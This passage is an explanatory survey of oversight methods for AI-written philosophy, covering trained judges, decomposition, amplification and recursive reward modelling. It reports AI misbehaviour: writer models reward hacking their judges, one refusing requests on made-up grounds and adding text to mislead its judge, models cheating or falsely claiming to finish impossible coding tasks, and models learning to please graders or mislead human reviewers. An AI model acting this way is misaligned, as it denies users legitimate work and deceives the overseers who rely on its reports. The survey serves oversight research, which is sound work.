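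The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and, for each split, trained the judge for three passes through the training set. The trained judge beat the original on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both of those models reasoned in full and rated each critique three times.

On the one split where the researchers tried longer training, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three epochs and to 0.053 after twelve, although the longer run used 262 training critiques instead of 343. After twelve epochs the judge had improved on unseen critiques, even though it also reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, which is often a sign that a model has merely memorised them.

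Most of the gains came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge scored none that high. The original Qwen overrated only 10% of the equally bad human-written critiques, so the fluent, confident style of models may have raised its ratings. Another possible reason for the difference is that LMCA includes some model-written critiques because other judge models overrated them.

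To test whether the judge had only learned to spot the style of bad critiques, the researchers gave it rewritten versions. It still did better than the original model, and its ratings hardly changed. Results on Mandarin translations were less clear, because the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five splits. It may have had too little training. On the split with the longer training run, the error on translations fell from 0.098 to 0.055 after twelve epochs.

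The rewrites show that the judge does not depend on exact wording, but it could still use cues that survive rewriting, such as length, since the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong. A harder test would rewrite pairs of critiques to the same length and style, using pairs like the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, one of which attacks the wrong premise.

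The researchers left it to future work to train a writer against this judge, and they expected reward hacking to be a major challenge. Nobody seems to have published that experiment yet.

### Training a writer against a judge

Liu and colleagues treated the ratings of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate those ratings on a wide range of ordinary requests, used the small judges' ratings to train writer models, and then had the large model grade the writers' output.

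The judges that rated without reasoning agreed closely with the large model on a fixed set of answers. Yet every writer trained against them ended up severely reward hacking, scoring higher with its own judge and lower with the large model. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with the large model from 88 to 90, where 100 is perfect, but did not stop the large model's scores from falling.

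The conceptual reasoning judge has the same basic design. It rates in one pass, without reasoning first, and its score is the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Its low error on unseen critiques is therefore weak evidence that its scores would stay accurate if a writer were trained on them.

Writers trained against judges that reasoned before rating improved by the large model's standard as well as the judges', slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when Liu and colleagues read one writer's outputs, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused requests on made-up grounds and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. This writer, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, also scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which put it ahead of Gemini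 2.5.

Anyone reading those outputs would have noticed the trick, so occasional human checks would stop it, though they might not stop a subtler one. A short trial run might also miss the problem, since one of 500 steps would have ended before the rapid rise began.

The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues is closer to philosophy. They took moral dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that, as formalised, either duty could be fulfilled, but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. A small model from Google's Gemma 4 family wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned viewpoint, such as Kant's or a utilitarian's. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and these comparisons determined the arguments' scores. The model judged human-written arguments reasonably well, agreeing with human raters 79% of the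 time when it preferred the same argument in both orders.

Training made the model more decisive but did not improve its moral judgement. On ambiguous moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It still sided with whoever was telling the story 44% of the time, compared with 45% before training, even when it had heard the same conflict from the other side. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

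The model's style shifted toward what was rewarded. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest to reach. That would be a problem in philosophy, where the work often starts with questioning the premise.

Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty. The penalty compared each answer with the other seven in its group, so it had no effect when all eight got longer together. Any group-based score can fail to penalize a flaw that every answer in the group shares.

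In the main run, training acted directly only on the model's visible answers, not on the reasoning it wrote first. When training also included that reasoning, the model regained 2.1 points of accuracy on fables but accepted users' framing even more often. These results come from one small model with one run per set-up, and no human rated the trained model's arguments. A larger model trained with an independent judge might do better.

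### How training selects the errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues expect training for approval to leave a model with mainly the errors that reviewers miss. To see how this can happen, suppose 40% of a model's arguments are sound, 30% have an obvious flaw that reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 30% have a subtle flaw that they catch one time in ten. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 1 for sound arguments, 0.1 for obviously flawed ones and 0.9 for subtly flawed ones.

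After five training steps like those in the first example, 68% of the arguments are sound, 31% have a subtle flaw and fewer than 1% have an obvious one. The model is much better than it was before training, but reviewers now notice the flaw in only 11% of the flawed arguments they read, down from 50%.

Reviewers also reject some sound arguments, perhaps because they dislike the conclusion. If they reject 15%, sound arguments receive an average reward of 0.85, slightly less than subtly flawed ones. The share of sound arguments then rises from 40% to about 51% within four steps, but falls to 23% by step 30. The approval rate keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only that rate would have no reason to stop training.

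Human philosophers write for referees, so their published errors must also be disproportionately the kind that referees miss. The difference in degree is large, however, since a philosopher may receive a few hundred referee reports in a career, while each writer model in Liu and colleagues' experiment could receive scores for more than a million outputs. Bowkis and colleagues add that models make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have little practice in catching. Models trained against the same reward model also inherit the same biases, so one model's approval of another's work may add little.

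The incentive to fake success is greatest when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Programmers can detect this by running the code, but philosophers who ask for a refutation of an argument may not know that the argument is sound, and would then have trouble recognizing that the refutation is fake.

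*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training with rewards based on human preferences can make models more convincing to human reviewers without making them more accurate. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was right. Training the models this way raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. The models were weak by today's standards, and the study could detect the problem only because its tasks had known answers.

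### Pleasing the grader

Besides specific tricks, a model might learn the general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test for this. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents in which the grader liked one thing and another authority, such as the users, liked something else. The versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

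The effect may depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, and the two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, for example, skill at finding counterexamples might help with a few of them, while guessing what the grader likes helps with nearly all. Adding philosophy to a broad mix of training tasks could therefore strengthen grader-pleasing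 more than philosophical skill. If a rubric's wording suggests that its author is a utilitarian, the model can earn points by agreeing with utilitarianism, and there is no answer key to show whether that answer is right.

### Remedies

Developers could have experts rate the writer's latest work at regular intervals and retrain the judge on the new ratings. The conceptual reasoning judge provides some evidence that this could work, because it stopped giving top scores to bad critiques in the test set after training on a few hundred ratings. At ten minutes per critique, 343 ratings take about 57 hours, so a company could afford many rounds, though whole essays would take much longer to rate. It is unknown whether the judge would stay accurate as the writer found new weaknesses in it. The trained judge gave none of the 58 bad critiques a top score, but a sample this small cannot rule out a failure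 rate of up to about 5%, and a writer that produces thousands of critiques would find such failures quickly.

New ratings also cannot remove errors that the experts share. Disagreement among the experts sets another limit, and Epoch AI reports that LMCA's creators estimate it at a correlation of about 0.85. Once a writer's threads differ by less than the experts typically disagree, further training mostly teaches the writer the raters' personal tastes.

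Using several judges makes it harder to exploit any one judge's quirks. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judge models rate 2,000 answers, each with a rubric for a different quality, such as clarity or logical consistency. The average of the ten explained 50% of the variation in preferences, compared with 35% for the best single judge. A learned combination explained 58% and held up better when the researchers distorted the judges' scores. However, the preferences came from models playing characters such as a professor or a child, and the researchers did not train a writing model against the combined score.

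How much it helps to use several judges depends on whether they make different mistakes. If ten judges each miss a flaw 20% of the time, independently, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If similar training makes them all miss the same 5% of flaws, adding more such judges will never bring the miss rate below 5%, and the writer's remaining errors will be concentrated among the flaws they all miss.

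Developers can also limit how far the writer optimises. The standard method is a KL penalty, but it did not prevent reward hacking when Liu and colleagues tried it with judges that rated without reasoning. Stopping early should work better, because the writers often improved before they got worse. In the calculation with subtle flaws, the best time to stop was after three or four steps. To find that point, developers need a measure of quality that the training cannot influence. Llama's refusals succeeded with two strong judge models, which suggests that the measure should not be another model. Instead, a separate panel of philosophers could rate a sample of the writer's work every few dozen steps, without knowing which stage it came from, and the developers would stop training when the ratings stopped rising. They would have to keep these ratings out of the training data, or the writer would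 start to learn the panel's blind spots too.

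## Splitting a question into parts and recombining the answers

A panel of philosophers can catch reward hacking only if its members can tell good work from bad, and a long argument may contain more than they can reliably check. Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks that are easier to do or judge. People who cannot judge a twenty-page essay as a whole might still judge each of its steps correctly. Someone also has to choose the steps and combine the verdicts into one.

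### A person who consults copies of themselves

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an ideal version of this method. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine to help him. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best precise definition so far of a person's enlightened judgement.

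Factored cognition means breaking thought into many small, mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, gives an example. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate in the same way, the third level down has a million workers, who put in 250,000 hours between them. These workers are only useful if a hard question can be broken into 15-minute pieces.

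Amplification replaces the copies with a language model. A person, or another model, organises many calls to the model to answer harder questions than one call can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. Call the model X and the person H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H takes a question, asks X a series of subquestions and then writes a final answer. A program records the whole exchange.
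2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without any subquestions.

As X improves, the team of H′ and X improves too, and X keeps training to match the team. One of the five test tasks shows this progress. A table maps each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the question is where a given number ends up after, for example, 40 applications of the table. H′ can ask X where the number is after 20 applications, and then where the resulting number ends up after 20 more. At first X answers at random, but H′ can look up single applications, so it can work out two or three applications without X's help. Once X has learned to answer those questions, the team can handle four to seven applications,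 then eight to 15, and two stages later up to 63.

X learned the five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Accuracy dropped slightly with each level of difficulty, because a harder question needs several correct sub-answers.

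In this method, the only standard for a good answer comes from how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. This makes little difference for the table of numbers, since any sensible way of combining the answers gives the same result, but it matters a great deal in philosophy. If H thinks intuitions about strange cases are worthless, X will learn to discount them, and training with a different H would lead X to do philosophy differently.

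### The experience machine, worked to the leaves

Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Kierans and colleagues used in their test of moral arguments, gives you a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. Does it refute the view that only pleasure is good for us? One way to split the question is as a tree, whose final subquestions are called leaves:

| Leaf | Answer | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
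| 1. What does the view claim? | Only pleasure is good for us in itself. Friendship and knowledge are good for us as far as they bring pleasure. | Checkable: read its defenders |
| 2. What does the story stipulate? | Life in the machine is more pleasant than life outside, and seems real to the person living it. | Checkable: read the story |
| 3. Does the view imply that life in the machine would be better for you? | Yes. | Checkable: it follows from 1 and 2 |
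| 4. Do people want to plug in? | Most say no. Asked to imagine that they are already plugged in and can leave, roughly half choose to stay. | Checkable: run surveys |
| 5. Do those who refuse think the machine would be worse *for them*? | Some may refuse out of duty to their families, fear of a breakdown or attachment to the life they know. | Partly checkable: vary the story |
| 6. Is their opinion evidence about what is good for us? | Disputed. | Judgement |
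| 7. Does that evidence outweigh the case for the view? | Disputed. | Judgement |

Leaf 6 can be split further into three clearer questions. Are intuitions about well-being reliable in everyday cases? Does that reliability extend to a machine nobody has ever used? Would people have the same intuition even if only pleasure were good for them, perhaps because evolution favoured an interest in the real world? The second question is about as hard as leaf 6 itself, and no survey will settle it.

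Most of the uncertainty is in the last three leaves. Suppose someone takes the leaves in order and, given the earlier answers, is 99% confident in each of the first four answers and 70% confident that each of the last three is yes. They should then be about 33% confident that the machine refutes the view. Becoming certain of the first four answers would raise this only to 34%, while raising confidence in one of the last three from 70% to 90% would bring it to 42%.

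The split is still useful. An essay that claims hedonists must deny the value of friendship gets leaf 1 wrong, and a reader can catch that without having an opinion about the machine. Two philosophers who disagree about the whole question may also find that they agree on the first five leaves and differ only about the use of intuitions.

### Early experiments

The first tests used people instead of models. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a late 2018 experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, using the existing code and a page of notes, then handed it to someone who hadn't seen it. They started 40 puzzles and solved four in a total of 48 hours. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and so might have solved 32 or more in the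 same time.

The comparison is rough, because the players had no practice and many puzzles got only a few turns, but the failures are still informative. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a bug in a single line of code was never fixed because nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which can be done without understanding the puzzle.

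Ought (2020) instead split the evaluation of an argument into steps. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations as evidence against it. Judges who had not read the review then each saw only one step and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

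The test used 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the method accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. A shorter version without subclaims did nearly as well, accepting nine true claims and two false ones.

Both results are for settings the researchers chose afterwards to keep false acceptances low. For the full arguments, a step passed only if practically the most sceptical judge gave it a score of at least 23%. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' scores.

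When the method wrongly accepted a claim, it was usually because judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. In one example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a banned film's *political statement* had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. This mistake is familiar in philosophy, where premises often support a conclusion very close to, but not the same as, the one the author draws.

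In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People rated each summary only against the text it was made from, so nobody had to read 100,000 words to give feedback. Each rating would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had rated summaries against whole books.

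To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen, and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than human summaries and tended to list events without connecting them. The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors from the lower levels accumulated.

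A general difficulty for oversight is that the final text can be false even when every rater does their job well. If a passage summary gets a fact wrong, the next summary up can repeat the mistake and still summarize its input accurately. A reader can trace a sentence back down the tree to the original passage, but only if they already suspect the sentence is wrong.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

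Models can now do both the splitting and the subtasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of discs between pegs in over a million steps without a mistake. It gave each step to a separate model call, took a vote among several attempts, and discarded attempts that showed signs of confusion. Voting can make such a long run reliable. If each attempt is independently wrong 1% of the time, a majority of nine attempts is wrong about once in 80 million steps, so the probability that a million steps all succeed is nearly 99%.

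But the rules of the puzzle determine what each step is and which move is right. Philosophy has no such list of steps, and the attempts may all contain the same mistake, just as most people make the same mistake in the problem about Mary and her ace.

Splitting also helps models with very long texts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model search a long input with code and call itself on pieces of it, so that it could handle inputs more than ten times longer than it could otherwise read. On four kinds of task with GPT-5, the median gain was 26% over a method that repeatedly compresses the text, and 13% over the coding assistant Claude Code. The recursive calls may not be the reason for these gains, though. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared the recursive method with a version that made no recursive calls and instead used the model's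 own uncertainty to revise its search programs. On inputs of 131,000 tokens or more, this version could be both faster and more accurate.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) offers a theory of when to split a long text, based on three sources of error: connections between parts that no single part reveals, confusion that grows with the length of the input, and mistakes in combining the results. If confusion grows with the square of the length, ten pieces, each a tenth as long, produce 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10 as much confusion in total as the whole text. If confusion grows only in proportion to length, splitting leaves the total unchanged and still adds the other two kinds of error. There is therefore less reason to split long texts as models get better at reading them.

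Two studies from 2026 tested whether splitting questions helps people judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It did not change on detecting deception, and it fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on only a few questions, but the pattern fits the theory, because the gains came where the parts were fairly independent.

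Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a similar method with Google's Gemini on 3,957 items. The majority answer of three people was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. But on the items Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. Overall accuracy rose only because people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right.

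The interface may partly explain the drop. On one set of questions, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. The study did not assign the conditions at random, so it cannot prove that the assistance caused the drop. But a method that raises average accuracy while people miss more of the model's errors is a poor form of oversight, because the purpose of oversight is to catch those errors.

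### Insight, context and the choice of parts

Critics of decomposition can object that a philosophical insight requires one mind to consider the whole question. To invent the coins case, Gettier had to see that a belief could be justified, rest on a falsehood and still turn out to be true. Two workers, one asked to find a justified belief and the other a belief that was true by luck, would probably never have produced the case.

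Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. The trained model may learn to treat a question as a whole instead of following the split that produced its training data. The team of copies can also be inefficient, since the model has something better to imitate even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. But if no team of copies ever finds a case like Gettier's, this training gives the model no example of one.

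A better reply is to have one person or model invent the case and to split up the checking. Once someone has written the coins case, four people can each answer one question about it: whether the belief is true, whether Smith holds it, whether Smith is justified, and whether Smith knows. Ought made a similar change when it went from splitting the work to splitting the evaluation of the work.

Evaluating a text can also require reading all of it. One of Ought's reviewers used a long paragraph to convey a high opinion of a film, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, and short quotations could not reproduce the effect. An argument that rests on many small considerations would be just as hard to convey through short quotations.

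Another objection is that context gets lost between the parts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. Wu and colleagues' model, which read only that passage in full, reported a marriage proposal, although the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. The model also received summaries of earlier passages, but these help little when a later chapter reveals why a detail mattered, as in a detective story. Signs of growing resentment may also be too minor individually to appear in any chapter summary, yet together form a main theme of the book.

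For essays this is now much less of a problem. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, while recent tests use inputs long enough to hold ten philosophy papers. A model can read the whole essay and still answer a question about one step. It can also compare every pair of claims to check that terms like "pain" keep the same sense. But the answers about each part become somewhat less independent, since a model that has read a persuasive essay may be more lenient towards its weakest step.

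The best-supported objection is that splitting the question itself takes philosophical skill. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, people had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini split this task into questions about the conversations' surface content, such as gardening advice. None of the subtasks concerned deception, so even perfect answers to all of them would not have helped. Similarly, someone could split the question about the experience machine into questions about its cost, reliability and legal status, and never ask whether intuitions are evidence.

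One reply is that splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. The toy tasks suggest this, though their splits were known in advance. Philosophers could record how they split real questions, and H′ could learn from those records. Xu and colleagues recommend prompts that keep the original question in view. It would also help to check, before anyone answers the leaves, whether their answers would settle the original question. The gardening split clearly fails this check, but the check might well miss a subtler gap, like the one in the argument about the banned film.

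### Three judges and a contradiction

Even when the parts are well chosen, the way of combining the verdicts can determine the result. Take two claims from the experience machine example:

- P: people who refuse the machine think it would be worse for them.
- Q: such opinions are evidence about what is good for us.

Suppose that the machine counts against the view that only pleasure is good for us exactly when both claims are true.

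| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's verdicts contradict each other, as those of Betz and Richardson's models did. This is called the discursive dilemma. A system that collects verdicts on the leaf questions will conclude that the machine counts against the view, but the same three people would decide that it does not if they voted on the conclusion directly.

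Voting on the conclusion avoids the contradiction but gives up the benefit of splitting. Ought's strict setting also avoids the contradiction. It passes a step only when even the most sceptical judge finds it plausible, so both P and Q fail here and the system agrees with the majority on the conclusion. However, this setting rejected 14 of Ought's 24 true claims.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If each "yes" becomes 0.9, each "no" becomes 0.1, and every judge treats P and Q as independent, the average probability is 0.63 for both P and Q. Multiplying these averages gives 0.40, but the judges' own probabilities for "P and Q" average 0.33.

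### Ten findings that share an assumption

Combining the answers is even harder when they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten thought experiments each seem to show that something besides pleasure is good for us. Assume that if this claim is true, all ten are certain to support it. If it is false, there is a 10% chance that they share a mistaken assumption, such as the assumption that intuitions about strange cases are a reliable guide to what is good for us, and all ten still support the claim. In the remaining 90% of cases, each supports it with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others.

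If the claim is false, the probability of any one favourable result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Someone who treats the ten as independent will calculate

(1/0.55)¹⁰ ≈ 395

and conclude that the results favour the claim by 395 to 1. The correct calculation considers all ten together:

1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.9

So the ten findings favour the claim by only about 10 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should be 91% confident, not 99.7%. The first five findings already give almost 8 to 1, and more findings of this kind can never raise the figure above 10 to 1. Checking the assumption helps far more. If a check cuts the chance that the assumption fails from 10% to 1%, the same ten findings favour the claim by about 91 to 1.

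Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods do not handle answers that depend on each other. Their example is ten AI-written papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming. Each paper may be correct up to its stated uncertainty, yet all ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some of these links are hard to find because they do not show up in any pair of papers. Similarly, if two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

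Most existing methods avoid the problem by assuming that combining the answers is simple. For example, debate between models treats a claim as a deductive argument, so a judge can test it by inspecting a single branch. This works for leaf 3 of the experience machine example, but not for a conclusion that rests on many uncertain findings together. Bowkis and colleagues also object that the methods assume one person can judge each subtask correctly, even a fuzzy one such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new model. In the philosophical example, leaves 6 and 7 require similarly fuzzy judgments.

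They propose several remedies. One is to borrow Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering, which map how uncertainties depend on each other. In the calculation above, this means giving the shared assumption its own leaf, which works only if somebody has noticed it. Researchers could also test how well models predict sets of related events, to see whether the models can combine correlated answers. They could test new oversight methods on non-experts, using questions with correlated parts that experts can already answer. In another proposed exercise, one team would have a model hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them.

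Their most original proposal is to have a model condense a large body of research into a few new pieces that people can check closely. The model would be scored on how well another model could predict the full collection's conclusions from the condensed version. With fewer pieces to combine, a reader is more likely to notice an assumption that the pieces share. But the score measures faithfulness to the collection, so if all ten thought experiments rest on a false assumption, a condensed version that repeats it will predict their conclusions perfectly.

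Another option is to use judges who make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with models' errors, while the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78% to 79% of the time with a person and a model, but only 75% with the two models. People's errors became more like the model's once they had seen its suggestions, so it would make sense to collect people's answers before showing them the suggestions.

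Knowing which answer to trust is harder. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and judges. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules did 0.3 points worse on average than always trusting either the people or the model, whichever was more accurate overall.

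## Recursive reward modelling and model-written criticism

Choosing between a person's finished verdict and a model's is hard. A model can also help earlier, while the person is still forming a judgement, which developers can then use to train the next model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called this recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and proposed it for work that is too technical, complex or unfamiliar for people to judge unaided.

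### The procedure

The method repeats ordinary reward modelling in rounds, and from the second round on, people have help with their judgements:

1. People judge outputs on a task they can assess unaided. A reward model *R*₁ learns from their judgements, and an agent *A*₁ trains against *R*₁.
2. *A*₁ helps people judge outputs on a harder task. *R*₂ learns from these assisted judgements, and *A*₂ trains against *R*₂.
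3. *A*₂ helps people judge a still harder task, and so on.

If *H*(*x*) is a person's unaided judgement of an output *x*, and *H*(*x*, *y*) is the judgement they reach with help *y*, then

*R*₁(*x*) ≈ *H*(*x*), and *R*ₖ(*x*) ≈ *H*(*x*, *A*ₖ₋₁(*x*)) for *k* > 1

and each *A*ₖ trains to get a high average score from *R*ₖ. The agents have different tasks. If *A*₂ writes philosophy papers, *A*₁ might summarise their arguments, and people would train *A*₁ by judging its summaries. *A*₂ can write its papers however it likes, because only the evaluation is split into parts.

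Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn what people want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They admit that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, but they expect it to hold if the answer has to include an explanation.

The recursion adds two requirements. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the main one, and the helpers together have to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, training may push that aspect in any direction.

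Leike and colleagues compare the method to logical formulas. Without a helper, the task has the form ∃*x* φ(*x*), where the agent looks for an *x* and a person checks whether φ(*x*) holds. With one helper, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*). In philosophy, *x* could be a definition of knowledge, *y* a possible counterexample, and φ(*x*, *y*) the claim that the definition survives it. The agent looks for a definition that survives every case, while the helper looks for a case that refutes it. The person only has to judge one definition against one case, which is much easier than thinking of all the cases. But this works only if the helper finds the damaging case and the person judges it correctly.

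### A philosophy paper with four helpers

Suppose *A*₂ has written a paper arguing that we must keep our promises to people who have died, because breaking one wrongs the dead person. Four helpers report to the philosopher who will rate it:

| Helper | Report | How people can judge the report |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation checker | One quotation leaves out the word "usually". | Look at the book. |
| Premise reconstructor | The argument has four premises, and the conclusion follows from them. | Compare the list with the paper and check the logic. |
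| Counterexample searcher | A dying gangster made his son promise to kill a rival. | Consider whether breaking this promise wrongs the gangster. |
| Precedent finder | An older article makes nearly the same argument. | Read the article. A missed article is much harder to notice. |

The philosopher still has to decide how much each report matters. Perhaps the misquotation is trivial, the gangster is an exception the paper can allow for, and the older article makes the paper less original but no less convincing.

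Recursive reward modelling requires a helper's task to be simpler than the task it helps evaluate. Checking a philosophy paper's quotations is clearly easier than writing the paper, but finding counterexamples may not be, since Gettier became famous for a three-page paper that did little else. People can still train a model to find counterexamples because they can judge a proposed one in minutes. However, the most valuable helper may also be the one that least meets the requirement of a simpler task.

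### How a helper's flaw passes upward

Suppose the paper's first premise is that we would blame someone who broke a deathbed promise. It does not follow that the promise-breaker wrongs the dead person, because we would also blame someone who wrecked a coral reef for fun, and it is unclear whether that wrongs anybody.

The premise reconstructor learned from readers who preferred tidy arguments, so it restates the premise as "breaking a deathbed promise wrongs the person who died", which makes the argument look valid. The counterexample searcher works from the same list of premises, so it never tests the step from blame to wronging. The philosopher rates the paper highly, *R*₂ learns to reward such papers, and *A*₂ writes more of them. If *A*₂ then helps people judge whole books, its summaries may contain the same substitution.

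The philosopher could catch an omission by comparing the helper's list with the paper, but the helper is meant to save them that work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked an AI agent's work from a detailed record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. False alarms are less dangerous than omissions, which leave the philosopher nothing to look up, because they can check a quotation that the helper wrongly reports as inaccurate.

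Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate. In a simple model, the share of flawed work that the judges accept in round *k* is

*m*ₖ = *a* + *b* · *m*ₖ₋₁

where *a* is the share they would miss even with a perfect helper, and *b* measures how strongly the previous round's misses carry over. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, the share never exceeds 10%. With *b* = 1.2, it reaches 37% by the fifth round, if the first helper makes no mistakes. Values of *b* above 1 are possible because training makes the flaws that judges miss more common. To dampen errors, Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents together or training agents to look for mistakes. One agent could also criticise the list of helper tasks for leaving something out.

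### Critiques as help

The most studied kind of helper writes critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary gave the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game.

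People who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone, though the largest increase was in minor flaws. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw, people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers who planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so people were not just accepting more bad objections.

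Leike, a co-author, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the result greatly increased his optimism about recursive reward modelling, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. A less encouraging finding in the paper is that people agreed about which of two critiques was better only around 75% of the time, about the same rate as for summaries. If critiques were much easier to judge than summaries, we would expect more agreement about them.

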